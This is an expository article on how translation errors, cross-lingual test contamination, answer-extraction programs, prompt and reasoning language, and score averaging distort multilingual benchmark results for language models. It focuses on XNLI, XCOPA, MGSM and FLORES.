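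Version 4 produces the smallest gaps. After fine-tuning a second model on paraphrased English data, Agrawal and colleagues found that the gap fell from 14.5 points in version 1 to 3.8 in version 4 for Swahili, and from 13.6 to 3.1 for Urdu. They present this as evidence that earlier work overestimated the cross-lingual gap. They are probably right, but 3.8 points is not an estimate of how much worse the model is in Swahili. In version 4, Google Translate translates the text into Swahili and back, and the model receives only the resulting English, so a model that knows no Swahili could get the same score. Version 4 measures how much of the meaning survives the two translations.

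Version 3 does test the model's Swahili, but that Swahili may be easier than what people write, because machine translation tends to follow the English more closely. Agrawal and colleagues measured the overlap between the words the model weighted heavily in English and those it weighted heavily in the translation. In Urdu the overlap was 0.43 for machine translations and 0.38 for human ones. A model that learned inference in English should do better on text that follows the English closely. The 12-point gap in Swahili is free of the human translators' mistakes, but it may therefore be smaller than the gap on ordinary Swahili.

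Other tests are affected to different degrees. MLQA asks for an answer from a passage, and its translators saw the sentence containing the answer when they translated each question. In Hindi, versions 2 and 4 of MLQA gave the same score, 78.4, which suggests that the human translations were sound. On PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, machine translations raised the score by 4.9 points in Korean and 4.4 in Chinese, but by less than two points in the European languages. Korean and Chinese both have a large amount of digital text, so having a lot of text does not guarantee good translations.

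### Translations that are correct but still lower the score

A translation can also lower a model's score without containing any mistake. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) traced one such effect to the separate translation of XNLI's premises and hypotheses. A word that appears in both English sentences may be translated in two different ways, so the translated pair has fewer words in common. Models trained on English inference data treat shared words as a sign of entailment, so they predict entailment too rarely on the translated pairs.

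XLM-R's answers fit this explanation. XNLI's items are split equally among three labels. XLM-R chose entailment for 32.4% of the English items but 27.0% of the translated ones, and it chose neutral for 37.8% of the translated ones. Adjusting the model to choose each label a third of the time in every language raised its average accuracy on the development items from 81.0% to 82.4%.

In a second, more surprising experiment, the team machine-translated the English training data into Finnish, which is not an XNLI language, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 76.5% in Swahili and from 74.5% to 77.9% in Urdu, while its English accuracy hardly changed. The model could not have learned any Swahili from Finnish sentences. It had apparently learned to rely less on shared words, since the translated Finnish pairs had the same defect as the test.

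To confirm that translation was the cause, Artetxe and colleagues had native Spanish speakers write a new inference test of 2,490 items, which professionals then translated into English. Although XLM-R had learned the task in English, it scored higher on the original Spanish (81.0%) than on the English translation (77.5%), reversing the usual gap. Training on translated text gave no clear improvement on the Spanish originals. At least part of the gap in XNLI therefore comes from the difference between original and translated text, and would appear in any language whose test items were translated.

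The team recommended writing items separately in each language, starting from a language other than English, or at least translating whole documents together. XCOPA is less prone to this problem than XNLI because one translator handled each whole item and knew the correct answer.

Upadhyay and Upadhya (2023), in *XNLI 2.0*, tried to repair the benchmark by retranslating all of it with Google Translate. They tested a smaller version of XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, on the old and new test sets.

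| Language | Original XNLI (%) | XNLI 2.0 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.7 | 83.7 | 0 |
| French | 76.8 | 78.7 | 1.9 |
| Hindi | 68.6 | 75.1 | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 65.0 | 68.7 | 3.7 |
| Urdu | 65.0 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

The model looks equally weak in Swahili and Urdu on the original test, but on the new one it scores five points higher in Urdu than in Swahili. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern a year later, with scores rising most in Urdu and less in Swahili.

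It is less clear that XNLI 2.0 is a better test. The paper's most striking example of a bad translation is a Swahili sentence about a broken Walkman that had become a string of repeated words. That sentence comes from the machine-translated training data distributed with XNLI, not from the human-translated test. The new version is readable, but it translates "Walkman" as *mtembezaji*, a noun for a person. The paper reports no relabelling by native speakers, so the higher scores could come from better translations, more literal ones, or both.

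### Translation errors in newer tests

Machine translation has improved a great deal since XNLI, and many newer tests depend on it entirely. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied a suite that the translation service DeepL had produced from English tests in 20 European languages. Some of the errors change the task completely:

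- In French, a question about whether an action is morally wrong offers *Faux*, which means factually false.
- In Danish, a science question about stopping distance asks about stopping time.
- In Slovene, a mathematics problem replaces feet with metres but keeps the numbers, so the expected answer no longer follows.

In each case a model had solved the English original and failed the translation.

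To estimate how much translation errors affect accuracy overall, the team had four language models mark the errors in a sample of items and compared the marks with the answers of eight other models. They adjusted for the language, the test, the model and whether the model had solved the same item in English. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error. GPT-5.2, whose marks agreed best with those of professional translators, found an error in 63% of cases, which implies that errors lowered accuracy by about 4.3 points overall. This is a rough estimate, because GPT-5.2's agreement with the professionals was only moderate and the analysis doesn't establish causation.

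Thellmann and colleagues estimated what each of the eight models would have scored without these errors, and the ranking stayed almost the same. A flawed test may therefore still help someone choose between two models for Slovene, even though it misstates how much worse each model is in Slovene than in English. The researchers also cite earlier work in which machine-translated tests overestimated ability, particularly in low-resource languages, so the direction of the error varies.

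Some developers still translate the parts of an item separately. According to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), this has produced questions and answers that do not fit together grammatically in languages such as Ukrainian. Professional translations can also contain errors. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Peter, Vilar and colleagues found errors in the professionally translated MGSM and released a corrected version.

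### How leaked items cross languages

Developers train models on huge collections of web text, and anyone can download XNLI and XCOPA, including the answers. A model can therefore be trained on test items unintentionally. Multilingual tests have the further problem that training on an item in one language can help the model answer the same item in another.

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, showed that training a model on translated test items can raise its score on the English originals. They translated three English tests into seven languages, trained a separate copy of each of two models on each translation until it had memorised the items, and then tested the copies on the originals. One of the models, LLaMA3-8B, scored 63.8% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, before this training. It scored 80.6% after training on the Spanish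 translation, 79.2% after the French and 66.2% after the Japanese. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 42.0% to at least 81.7% with every language. Results on a science test were mixed, and training on the Korean translation lowered the score by more than 14 points.

Yao and colleagues tested whether copies of a test in other languages raise scores in English. The audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues describes the reverse, in which English copies raise scores on translations. The reverse matters more to someone judging a model's Swahili, because English copies of tests are much more common online. Yao and colleagues did not test it, but it is plausible. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, cite research in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including low-resource ones.

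The usual defence is to search the training data for strings of words that also appear in a test. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training collection in 36 languages, the developers indexed every run of 8 to 13 words in the tests they wanted to protect, and removed documents that contained rare matches. This works well for exact copies, but the developers acknowledge that it misses translations. A Swahili translation of an English item, for example, shares almost no eight-word strings with the original.

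Checks that examine the model instead of its training data have a similar weakness. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU and tested them in English. All four improved, and the largest gain was from 57.7% to 69.0%. A standard check, which looks for words to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability, did no better than chance at picking out the leaked items. They proposed asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model gives the same answer in all three. After training on half of the Arabic items, this rate rose from 9% to 80% in one model but barely moved in the model with the largest gain in accuracy. A model that knows the answers would also be consistent, so the method is useful mainly for comparing a model with an earlier version of itself.

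FLORES is a translation test with the same sentences in about 200 languages. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Bloomz, a model whose developers had included FLORES in its training data. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures on a 100-point scale how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 when translating FLORES sentences into languages such as Tamil and Malayalam, but close to zero on other texts in the same languages. It had memorised the reference translations and could not really translate into these languages.

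Bloomz's memorisation was tied to the language it was writing. It could produce the memorised Tamil sentence from several source languages, sometimes from a poor paraphrase. The team then trained a clean model on FLORES between English and ten other languages. Its scores rose by up to 16 points on most pairs it had not trained on, such as French to Tamil, but fell for translation into Vietnamese and Swahili from most source languages. A high FLORES score for translation into one language therefore needs checking on other text, even if the developer excluded that pair from training.

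Tan and colleagues suggest replacing the names in the source sentences to see whether the score drops. When they replaced every name, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 points. The clean model also lost about 10, because the reference translations still contained the old names, so only the extra drop in Bloomz's score is evidence of memorisation.

### Which multilingual tests are suspect

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, checked whether seven open models had been trained on seven multilingual tests. The order of items in a published file is arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than a shuffled one. The team compared the published order with 768 random ones and flagged a test when the model gave the published order a clearly higher probability. They flagged XNLI in all seven models and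 XCOPA in six, and judged only 4 of the 49 pairs of model and test clean.

This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not settle the question for any one language. The team drew 5,000 items from each test, spread evenly over its languages (about 330 per language for XNLI), and reached a single verdict for the whole set, so the result could come mostly from a few languages. The result also does not show how many points the model gained. The method misses a lot of contamination as well. When Yao and colleagues applied it to their 48 deliberately contaminated models, it caught three, only one of which had trained on a translated copy.

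The 2026 audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues added two other methods and applied them to seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The first compares a model's behaviour on each original item with its behaviour on nine paraphrases. The second is a quiz that asks the model to pick an item's exact wording from five options, four of them near-copies, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

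| Test | Models flagged in earlier studies | Model–language pairs flagged by paraphrase method (%) | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 9 of 10 | 67.9 | 32.6 |
| XCOPA | 9 of 10 | not tested | not tested |
| XNLI | 7 of 10 | not tested | not tested |
| FLORES | 7 of 7 | 1.2 | not tested |
| MGSM | n/a | 45.5 | 30.9 |
| AfriMGSM | n/a | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| Global MMLU | n/a | 1.7 | 17.5 |
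| INCLUDE | n/a | 1.0 | 18.8 |

The paraphrase method's threshold would flag about 5% of clean pairs by chance, so rates of 1% or 2% are no evidence of leakage. PAWS-X and MGSM are the clearest cases of leakage. The low rates for Global MMLU and INCLUDE are encouraging but may not last, because both tests appeared at the end of 2024 and four of the seven models are no newer than that. The methods disagree sharply over FLORES, which shows that they detect different things, and it is hard to know which to believe when a model's training data is secret.

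The quiz also found more recognition of MGSM items in English (44.0% on average) than in other languages (29.6%). If that reflects a real difference in exposure, English scores are more inflated, and the gap between English and other languages looks wider than it is. But the quiz may also be weaker in other languages. GPT-4.1 wrote the near-copies, and in Amharic they differed from the originals by only about 6%, which makes the right answer almost impossible to pick out. Scores on identical English items also differed by up to 23 points depending on which test the prompt named.

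Checking the test items matters most for the 48 languages with only one dataset in the audit, where a faulty or leaked test leaves no sound evidence. The languages with the least data are also the most likely to have translated tests. Developers reported contamination testing for only 3 of the 23 model releases in the audit, and in all three cases they used methods designed for English.

### A procedure for one language

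Someone who depends on a test in one language can check it in a few days with the help of two native speakers:

1. **Find out how the items came about.** The paper should explain who translated them, whether the translators saw whole items or separate sentences, and whether anyone answered the items in this language afterwards. A check in French says little about Urdu.
2. **Have native speakers answer a random sample.** Two people should answer about 200 items without seeing the English or the official answers, and others should do the same with 200 English items. A difference of less than about 8 points could be chance.
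3. **Grade the errors.** The team behind *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), which rechecked a translation test in four languages, sorted errors into critical, major and minor. The critical ones, which change the answer, matter most for the score.
4. **Rescore the model on the sound items.** If the score rises by several points, the original figure understated the model. With a small sample, the new figure is itself uncertain.
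5. **Compare with a machine translation.** Where a good translation system exists, Agrawal and colleagues suggest scoring the model on a machine translation of the English originals as well. A much higher score there is a reason to inspect the human translations. The comparison is harder to make for tests in which the answer is a passage of the text, because translation moves the words around.
6. **Search for copies.** The team behind *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) checked Korean items against FineWeb-2, a large public collection of web text. It is worth searching for the English originals too. A match is evidence that models may have seen the item, but the absence of one is weak evidence that they have not.
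7. **Change the items and test again.** For multiple-choice tests, Yao and colleagues replace the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the questions, while a model that has memorised the answers tends to get confused.
8. **Look at the faulty items separately.** A model that gives the official answer to most of the items that native speakers judged to be wrong is probably not getting it from the sentence in front of it. It may have memorised the test, or it may be relying on superficial clues, and in both cases its score overstates how well it reads the language.

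## Choosing prompts and reading answers in each language

Even when a test's items are sound, a model's score depends on the prompt and on the program that extracts the answer from its reply. Developers usually design both in English first, and a choice that is harmless in English can lower the score by many points in another language.

The best-documented case is MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. In 2025, Peter and colleagues at Google tested 11 models on it. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French. The team then corrected the questions and the program that read the answers, without changing the models or the prompts, and GPT-5's scores rose to 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French.

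### Why French scored so low

MGSM's problems come from GSM8K, an English collection. Each takes two to eight steps to solve and has a whole number as its answer. According to *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, which introduced the test in 2022, the translators were native speakers with at least two years of professional experience, and they signed a promise not to use machine translation. A second translator checked a random subset. For French and most other languages, one person translated all the problems.

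Eight of the 11 models did worse in French than in Swahili, although models are trained on far more French. The pattern was also similar across models, so Peter and colleagues looked for faults in the test and found two.

Some of the German problems are mistranslated. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and "every second glass" costs 60% of that. The German version says "jedes weitere Glas", which means each additional glass. Four glasses would cost $16 in English and $14 in German, so a model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong, as with the faulty items in XNLI. Another German problem asks how many girls are in the scouts, while the English asks how many are not. In a third, "5 less" has become "5 times less".

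The other fault was in the program that read the answers. The prompt, in the language of the question, asked for reasoning steps and then the answer on the last line after a set word, such as "Answer:" in English or "Jibu:" in Swahili. The team took the program from a widely used page on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. It works as follows:

1. Find the answer word for the language and discard everything before it. If the word is missing, count the reply as wrong.
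2. Delete all commas.
3. Take the last number that remains, treating a full stop as a decimal point.
4. Drop any zeros at the end of the decimals.

These rules correctly turn an English "2,000" into 2000. But some French replies use a full stop to separate thousands, and the rules turn "2.000" into 2. They also turn "18,00", a French price with a decimal comma, into 1800. A model that answers a Swahili question correctly but writes "Answer" instead of "Jibu" gets no credit.

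Peter and colleagues replaced these rules with a simpler one. Their program takes the last number in the reply, drops a final ".00" or ",00", and removes all other separators. This works because MGSM's answers are whole numbers. On a test with decimal answers it would turn 4.5 into 45, and the team warns others to revise it before using it elsewhere.

The old program also distorted comparisons between models. On the original French questions, it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lead of 8.4 points over GPT-5 (88.4% to 80.0%). With the new program the lead was 1.2 points (91.2% to 90.0%), so most of the original gap came from how the two models write numbers.

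The new rule still makes mistakes, because the last number in a reply is not always the model's answer. Bajpai and colleagues found such replies when they ran 20 models on the corrected test, so they had three of the 20 judge each reply and took the majority verdict. They checked these judges on questions from another test whose answers are years, which a program can match exactly. Their figures for how often the judges agreed with the program conflict. One table shows more than 99.9% overall, while the text gives about 93% to 95% for languages such as English and Hindi and 72% to 83% for East Asian languages. They blame the exact matching for the lower rates. For Japanese or Chinese, it would be worth having a native speaker read some of the disputed replies before trusting either method.

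### How the team repaired the questions

Checking 2,500 translated problems by hand would have been slow, so Peter and colleagues used models to find and fix the faulty ones:

1. They put each problem to several models and flagged it if most of the strong models got it wrong.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the flagged problem again.
3. Gemini also checked that the new translation kept all the relevant facts.
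4. The team put the new version to the models. If they still failed, the team repeated the process or, where the English itself was ambiguous, reworded it.

The team changed 22 of the English problems (8.8%). One was wrong because it makes Adrien's salary 30% higher than Lylah's, but the official answer of $95,200 follows only if Lylah's is 30% lower than Adrien's. Most of the published examples are ambiguous. In one, a man needs 95 seconds for each of 60 potatoes, and the problem doesn't specify whether to give his total time in minutes (95) or seconds (5,700). Another requires the solver to count starfish as fish.

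The revision changed 15.8% of the questions on average, according to *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026). *AdaMame* (2026) reports between 22 and 52 changed questions out of 250, depending on the language. Most changes clarified the wording, and the next largest group corrected wrong values. *PluraMath* (2026) reports similar faults in PolyMath, a harder multilingual mathematics test, with translation errors as well as wrong answers in its English part.

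### What changed and what did not

Peter and colleagues also measured the two corrections separately. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and language | Original questions, old program | Original questions, new program | Corrected questions, old program | Corrected questions, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
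| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |
| GPT OSS 20B, English | 97.6 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 |

In French, the two corrections contributed about equally, and GPT-5's gap to English fell from 17.6 points to 1.2. The remaining gap is three problems and could easily be due to chance. In Japanese, the whole gain came from correcting the questions.

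Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, scored only 45.2% in Bengali, largely because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the old grading program did not match to the official answers. Correcting the program raised the score to 91.2%, and most of the rise came from converting those numerals to the digits 0 to 9. Before the correction, the model averaged 84.4% over the ten translated languages, which hid the low Bengali score and was barely above the 83.8% of the smaller Gemma 3 12B. After the correction, the averages were 94.9% and 90.4%, so the old scores had also hidden most of the larger model's advantage.

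The correction did not remove every gap. GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, compared with 22.0 points before. GPT-5 solved 98.4% of the same Swahili problems, so the questions can't be the main reason for the gap. GPT OSS 20B is weaker in Swahili, but its average of 95.8% over the ten languages doesn't show this, just as Gemma's average didn't show its low score in Bengali.

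The original version is still in use. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) builds new tests from it and gives Gemini 3.0 Pro scores of 90.7% on the original problems in French and 97.6% in Swahili. If a report shows a lower score in French than in Swahili, it probably used the uncorrected questions, the old program, or both.

### Whether the repair favours what models can solve

The repair flagged a problem only when strong models failed it, and accepted a new version only when they succeeded. If a translator had written a problem in correct, idiomatic Swahili that models could not follow, the procedure would replace it with Gemini's translation, which may be plainer, and the score would no longer reflect that weakness. The procedure also misses errors that do not stop models from answering. One German problem had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and the team found the error only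 by reading the question, because most models had inferred the intended day.

Peter and colleagues considered a possible advantage for Gemini and judged it negligible, because all the strong models solve nearly every problem. That is a fair reason to think Gemini did not gain on its rivals, but the corrected test could still be easier for every model than ordinary text in the language.

Most of the repair seems to have been legitimate. GPT-5 gained 10 points in French from the new program, with no question changed. Tests that did not use models' answers to select their translations also show smaller gaps between languages than the original MGSM. For *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) had native speakers check translated problem templates, then filled the templates with varying numbers. Qwen3-8B's best and worst scores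 among English, French and Spanish differed by 14.4 points on MGSM but 8.6 on the new problems. This comparison is only suggestive because the problems are different.

*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used professional translators to extend MGSM to 12 Southeast Asian languages. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 99.2% in English, 96.5% in the four languages with more resources and 96.4% in the other eight, which include Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Translation errors may explain some of this gap of about three points, so the best models' real gap on problems this easy is probably no larger.

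The procedure also needs models that already do well in the language. In Twi, a language of Ghana, DeepSeek V3 solves only 48.0% of the original problems in MGSM-Pro, and GPT-5 solves 46.8%. A rule that flags whatever most models get wrong would flag many sound problems, so native speakers have to check the problems in such languages.

### The wording and language of the prompt

Two teams can get very different scores from the same model on the same corrected problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 98.5% over the ten languages in Peter and colleagues' study and 54.0% in Bajpai and colleagues' study. Peter and colleagues' prompt asks for reasoning steps before the answer. Bajpai and colleagues' prompt asks only for an answer and ends with "Answer:", which probably led the model to reply without working the problem out. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in the second study support this explanation, since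 it averaged 98.2% when it could reason before replying and 55.6% when the researchers turned reasoning off. The gap to English was small in both studies, so the prompt affected the overall scores much more than it affected the differences between languages.

The language of a prompt can change the gap between a model's scores in English and in another language. In 2022, PaLM solved 44.4% of the Swahili problems when the prompt contained solved examples whose questions were in Swahili, and 24.8% when those questions were in English. PaLM's English score was 62.4% in both cases, so the choice of examples widened the gap from 18.0 points to 37.6. Developers now often leave out solved examples, but they still have to choose whether to write the instructions in English or in the language of the test.

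The evidence is mixed on whether English instructions work better. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) compares English instructions with instructions in the question's language, over three models and three benchmarks. With English instructions, accuracy was slightly lower and varied significantly more between languages (p < 0.05). In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a test of how people from different cultures react emotionally, both models did better with English prompts. In *Drivel-ology* (2025), English prompts did better than Mandarin ones on multiple-choice questions but worse on classification.

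Looking for one best prompt language therefore makes little sense. English instructions also leave part of a model's ability in another language untested. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) cites the objection that using English prompts to test knowledge of another language's grammar makes it hard to separate the model's ability to do the task from its understanding of the language. Someone whose users will write in Swahili should test with Swahili instructions, even if the model scores higher with English ones.

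The objection matters less when a model is grading answers instead of giving them, because the goal is then accurate grades. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that English instructions are sufficient, and often preferable, for grading answers in Spanish and Basque.

A model can also fail to follow the same instruction in every language. In the question-answering part of *DeepSEA*, the prompt requires an exact phrase from the passage, and the score depends on how many words match the official answer. GPT-5.6-Luna often paraphrased, and it scored 73.8 in English and 65.8 in the languages with fewer resources, while Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 87.9 and 81.7. GPT-5.6-Luna's low English score suggests that much of the loss is unrelated to language.

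### The language of the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in English. When Bajpai and colleagues tested two Gemini models on MGSM problems in other languages, about 99% of the words in the models' reasoning were English. Such a model's score on Swahili problems mostly measures whether it can read Swahili and then reason in English.

To find out how much this matters, Xu, Uemura and colleagues asked two models to reason either in English or in the language of the problem. The request was always in English, so only the language of the reasoning changed. They used MGSM problems with new numbers, which are harder for models than the originals. Even in English, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 96.8% to 83.1%. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

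| Language | DeepSeek V3, English reasoning | DeepSeek V3, reasoning in the problem's language | Gemini 2.5 Flash, English reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning in the problem's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7 | 91.8 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| French | 87.8 | 86.0 | 77.5 | 79.0 |
| Japanese | 79.8 | 82.8 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Swahili | 86.3 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Amharic | 71.9 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
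| Igbo | 64.6 | 61.3 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| Yoruba | 57.1 | 53.7 | 69.7 | 65.9 |

In the English row, the models reason in English both times and only the wording of the request differs, so differences of up to a point can arise without any change of language. In the four African languages, reasoning in English helped by 1.9 to 3.8 points. The team tested these differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems that a model solved in one condition but not the other, and found them significant for both models. The test was one-sided, so it could detect an advantage for English but not an advantage for another language, such as DeepSeek's three extra points from reasoning in Japanese.

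These effects are small compared with the gaps. DeepSeek's gap in Yoruba is about 36 points with English reasoning and 38 without it. Han and colleagues also found that models do better when they reason in English, especially for languages with few resources.

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language on MGSM, which tests school mathematics, and on translations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions. On both tests, Qwen3 32B was generally more accurate when it reasoned in English, and the advantage was much larger on the science questions. Results on school mathematics may therefore understate how much a model depends on English.

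Reasoning in English also has a drawback, because the model has to translate the question first and may mistranslate it. Saji and colleagues had another model examine the wrong answers that QwQ-32B reached through English reasoning on MGSM. In low-resource languages, it attributed 77% of the wrong answers to translation mistakes, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. They used the original MGSM, so some of these mistakes may be in the benchmark's questions. The results cover only open models and only mathematics and science.

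Which setting to test depends on who will read the reasoning. The relevant score is the one from reasoning in Swahili for a tutoring program that has to explain each step to a pupil in Swahili, and the one from reasoning in English for a system that returns only an answer.

### Translating the questions into English

Translate-test puts the problems into English first, so the model doesn't need to read the original language. On MGSM in 2022, it gave the best Swahili results for both models tested. GPT-3 solved 11.2% of the Swahili problems when it reasoned in Swahili, 20.8% when it reasoned in English, and 37.6% with translate-test, which used Google Translate.

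Current models can still gain a lot from it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tests a Llama model and a Qwen model on claims in Romanian and Greek. When the models were given the correct evidence, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Model and language | Original language (%) | Machine-translated into English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Romanian | 17.89 | 50.53 |
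| Llama, Greek | 24.74 | 64.21 |
| Qwen, Romanian | 34.21 | 42.63 |
| Qwen, Greek | 46.84 | 51.05 |

Llama scored 80% on the English claims, so translation closed a little over half of the gap between its Romanian and English scores. The study attributes part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation. A score as low as 17.89% could partly reflect answers in the wrong format, as in the Bengali case, so a tester should look at some of Llama's replies before concluding that it cannot read Romanian.

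Translation can also lower accuracy. *CulturALL* (2026) contains questions about everyday situations in particular cultures. Translating them into English lowered accuracy from 44.48% to 36.40%, perhaps because the translations lost cultural detail. Mathematics problems lose little meaning in translation, so gains from translating MGSM problems are a poor guide to how translation will affect questions about local customs.

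Comparing the two methods item by item shows where a model's difficulty lies. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) had a model answer each training question four times from the original and four times with an English translation. If the translation raised the share of correct answers by at least half, they concluded that the model had not understood the question reliably. They trained the model to ask for a translation only for such questions. For Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy on mathematics and science tests by 8.4 points over standard training. The trained model rarely asked for translations in high-resource languages and did so most often in low-resource ones, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training data.

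The same comparison would help diagnose a model's failures in a single language. If the model gets most of the failed items right when they are translated into English, its problem is reading the language. If it still fails most of them, it probably can't do the task in English either. Kang and Kim also found that models often expressed doubt about a question's meaning in their reasoning but then answered confidently, so the reasoning is worth reading where it is available.

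A translate-test score measures the translator and the model together. It is the right score for a product that will translate its users' questions, but it doesn't show how well the model would do without the translator. *BYOL* (2026) recommends translate-test for languages with too little text to train a model on, but the method needs usable translation in both directions, because the answer has to be translated back into the user's language. An MGSM score reflects translation in only one direction, from the user's language, because the answer is a number.

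## Combining language scores into one number

A multilingual test gives each model one score per language. XCOPA yields 11 scores, and a suite such as XTREME yields well over a hundred. Most readers see a pooled score, a single number that combines them. It is usually a plain average, but different pooling methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### The main formulas

The table shows the common formulas applied to one model, XLM-R Large, which Ponti and colleagues fine-tuned on English questions and tested on XCOPA. It was the best of their multilingual models and scored 84.2% in English. In the formulas, *s* is the score in one language, *m* the number of items in that language, *n* the number of languages other than English, and Σ a sum over those languages.

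| Pooled score | Formula | XLM-R Large on XCOPA |
|---|---|---|
| Average over languages | Σs / n | 69.1% |
| Average over items | Σ(m × s) / Σm | 69.1% |
| Lowest score | min s | 52.0% (Quechua) |
| Average gap to English | English score − average | 15.1 points |
| Average ratio to English | average / English score | 82.1% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | √(Σ(s − average)² / n) | 9.3 points |

The average over languages weights every language equally, while the average over items gives more weight to languages with more items. The two are equal for XCOPA because every language has the same 500 test items. They can differ a lot on TyDiQA, which has between 323 and 2,719 questions per language. If a model got 80% in the language with the most questions and 40% in the one with the fewest, the average over the two languages would be 60%, but the average over their questions would be about 76%.

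A third kind of average weights each language by its speakers. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, use a version from earlier research:

M = Σ d × u, where d = p^τ / Σp^τ

Here *u* is the model's score divided by the best possible score, usually the human score, and *p* is the number of speakers. The exponent τ sets how much the number of speakers affects a language's weight. With τ = 1, each language's weight is its share of all speakers, and with τ = 0 every language gets the same weight.

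Three of the languages in XNLI show the effect of weighting scores by number of speakers. Khanuja and colleagues count 691.6 million speakers of Hindi in India, 128.5 million of English and 63.2 million of Urdu, including people who speak them as second or third languages. XLM-R Large scores 75.6% in Hindi, 88.7% in English and 71.7% in Urdu. Before dividing by human performance, the plain average is 78.7% and the speaker-weighted average is 77.2%. If the Urdu score fell to the guessing rate, the plain average would drop by 12.8 points and the weighted average by only 2.7.

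Weighting languages by number of speakers makes sense for a company that wants to know how many people a model serves well, but it is usually worse than the plain average for someone judging a small language. Across the 23 languages in the Indian study, Hindi would get 44% of the weight and Bodo, with 1.6 million speakers, would get 0.1%.

The gap and the ratio to English can also differ on how far a language is behind English. Scores of 90% in English and 80% in another language give a gap of 10 points, as do scores of 40% and 30%, but the ratios are 89% and 75%. Both measures depend on the English score, so a model can improve on either by getting worse in English.

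### How an average hides a weak language

The more languages a benchmark has, the less any one of them affects the average. If one of *n* languages scores *d* points below the average of the others, the average over all *n* is only *d/n* points below the average of the others. If *k* languages each score *d* points below the average of the rest, the gap is *kd/n* points.

XCOPA gives a clear example. Ponti and colleagues published two averages for XLM-R Large: 69.1% over all 11 languages, and 72.8% over the nine languages that were in the text the model originally learned from. These are enough to work out how it did in the other two, Haitian Creole and Quechua:

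(11 × 69.1 − 9 × 72.8) / 2 ≈ 52.5

Because the published averages are rounded, this result could be off by up to half a point. In the paper's appendix, the model scores 52.8% on Haitian Creole and 52.0% on Quechua, where guessing would score 50%. So the model showed almost no ability in two of the 11 languages, and this lowered the average by only 3.7 points.

The nine-language average also includes a weak language, Swahili. Its score of 59.2% is about 15 points below the average of the other eight and lowers the nine-language average by 1.7 points. Ponti and colleagues also report an average of 74.6% over four languages, chosen because a rival model had been trained on them. The same model with the same training therefore has three published averages, and quoting only the highest would leave out every language in which it was weak.

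The rule also explains the average score of the compact model described earlier, which had no Thai in its training text. Its XNLI score in Thai was about 38 points below its scores in the other languages, but this lowered its average over 15 languages by only 2.5 points.

Averaging also dilutes improvements in a single language. Ponti and colleagues continued training a smaller version of XLM-R on Haitian Creole text, after replacing many of the words with English translations from a 5,000-entry dictionary. The model's XCOPA score in Haitian Creole rose from 49.2% to 58.6%. That is a large gain for speakers of the language, but it adds less than a point to an average over 11 languages.

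An average does set a floor under the lowest score, though often a useless one. The lowest score is smallest when every other language reaches the maximum possible score. If the average is *A* and the maximum is *M*, then

lowest score ≥ A − (n − 1)(M − A)

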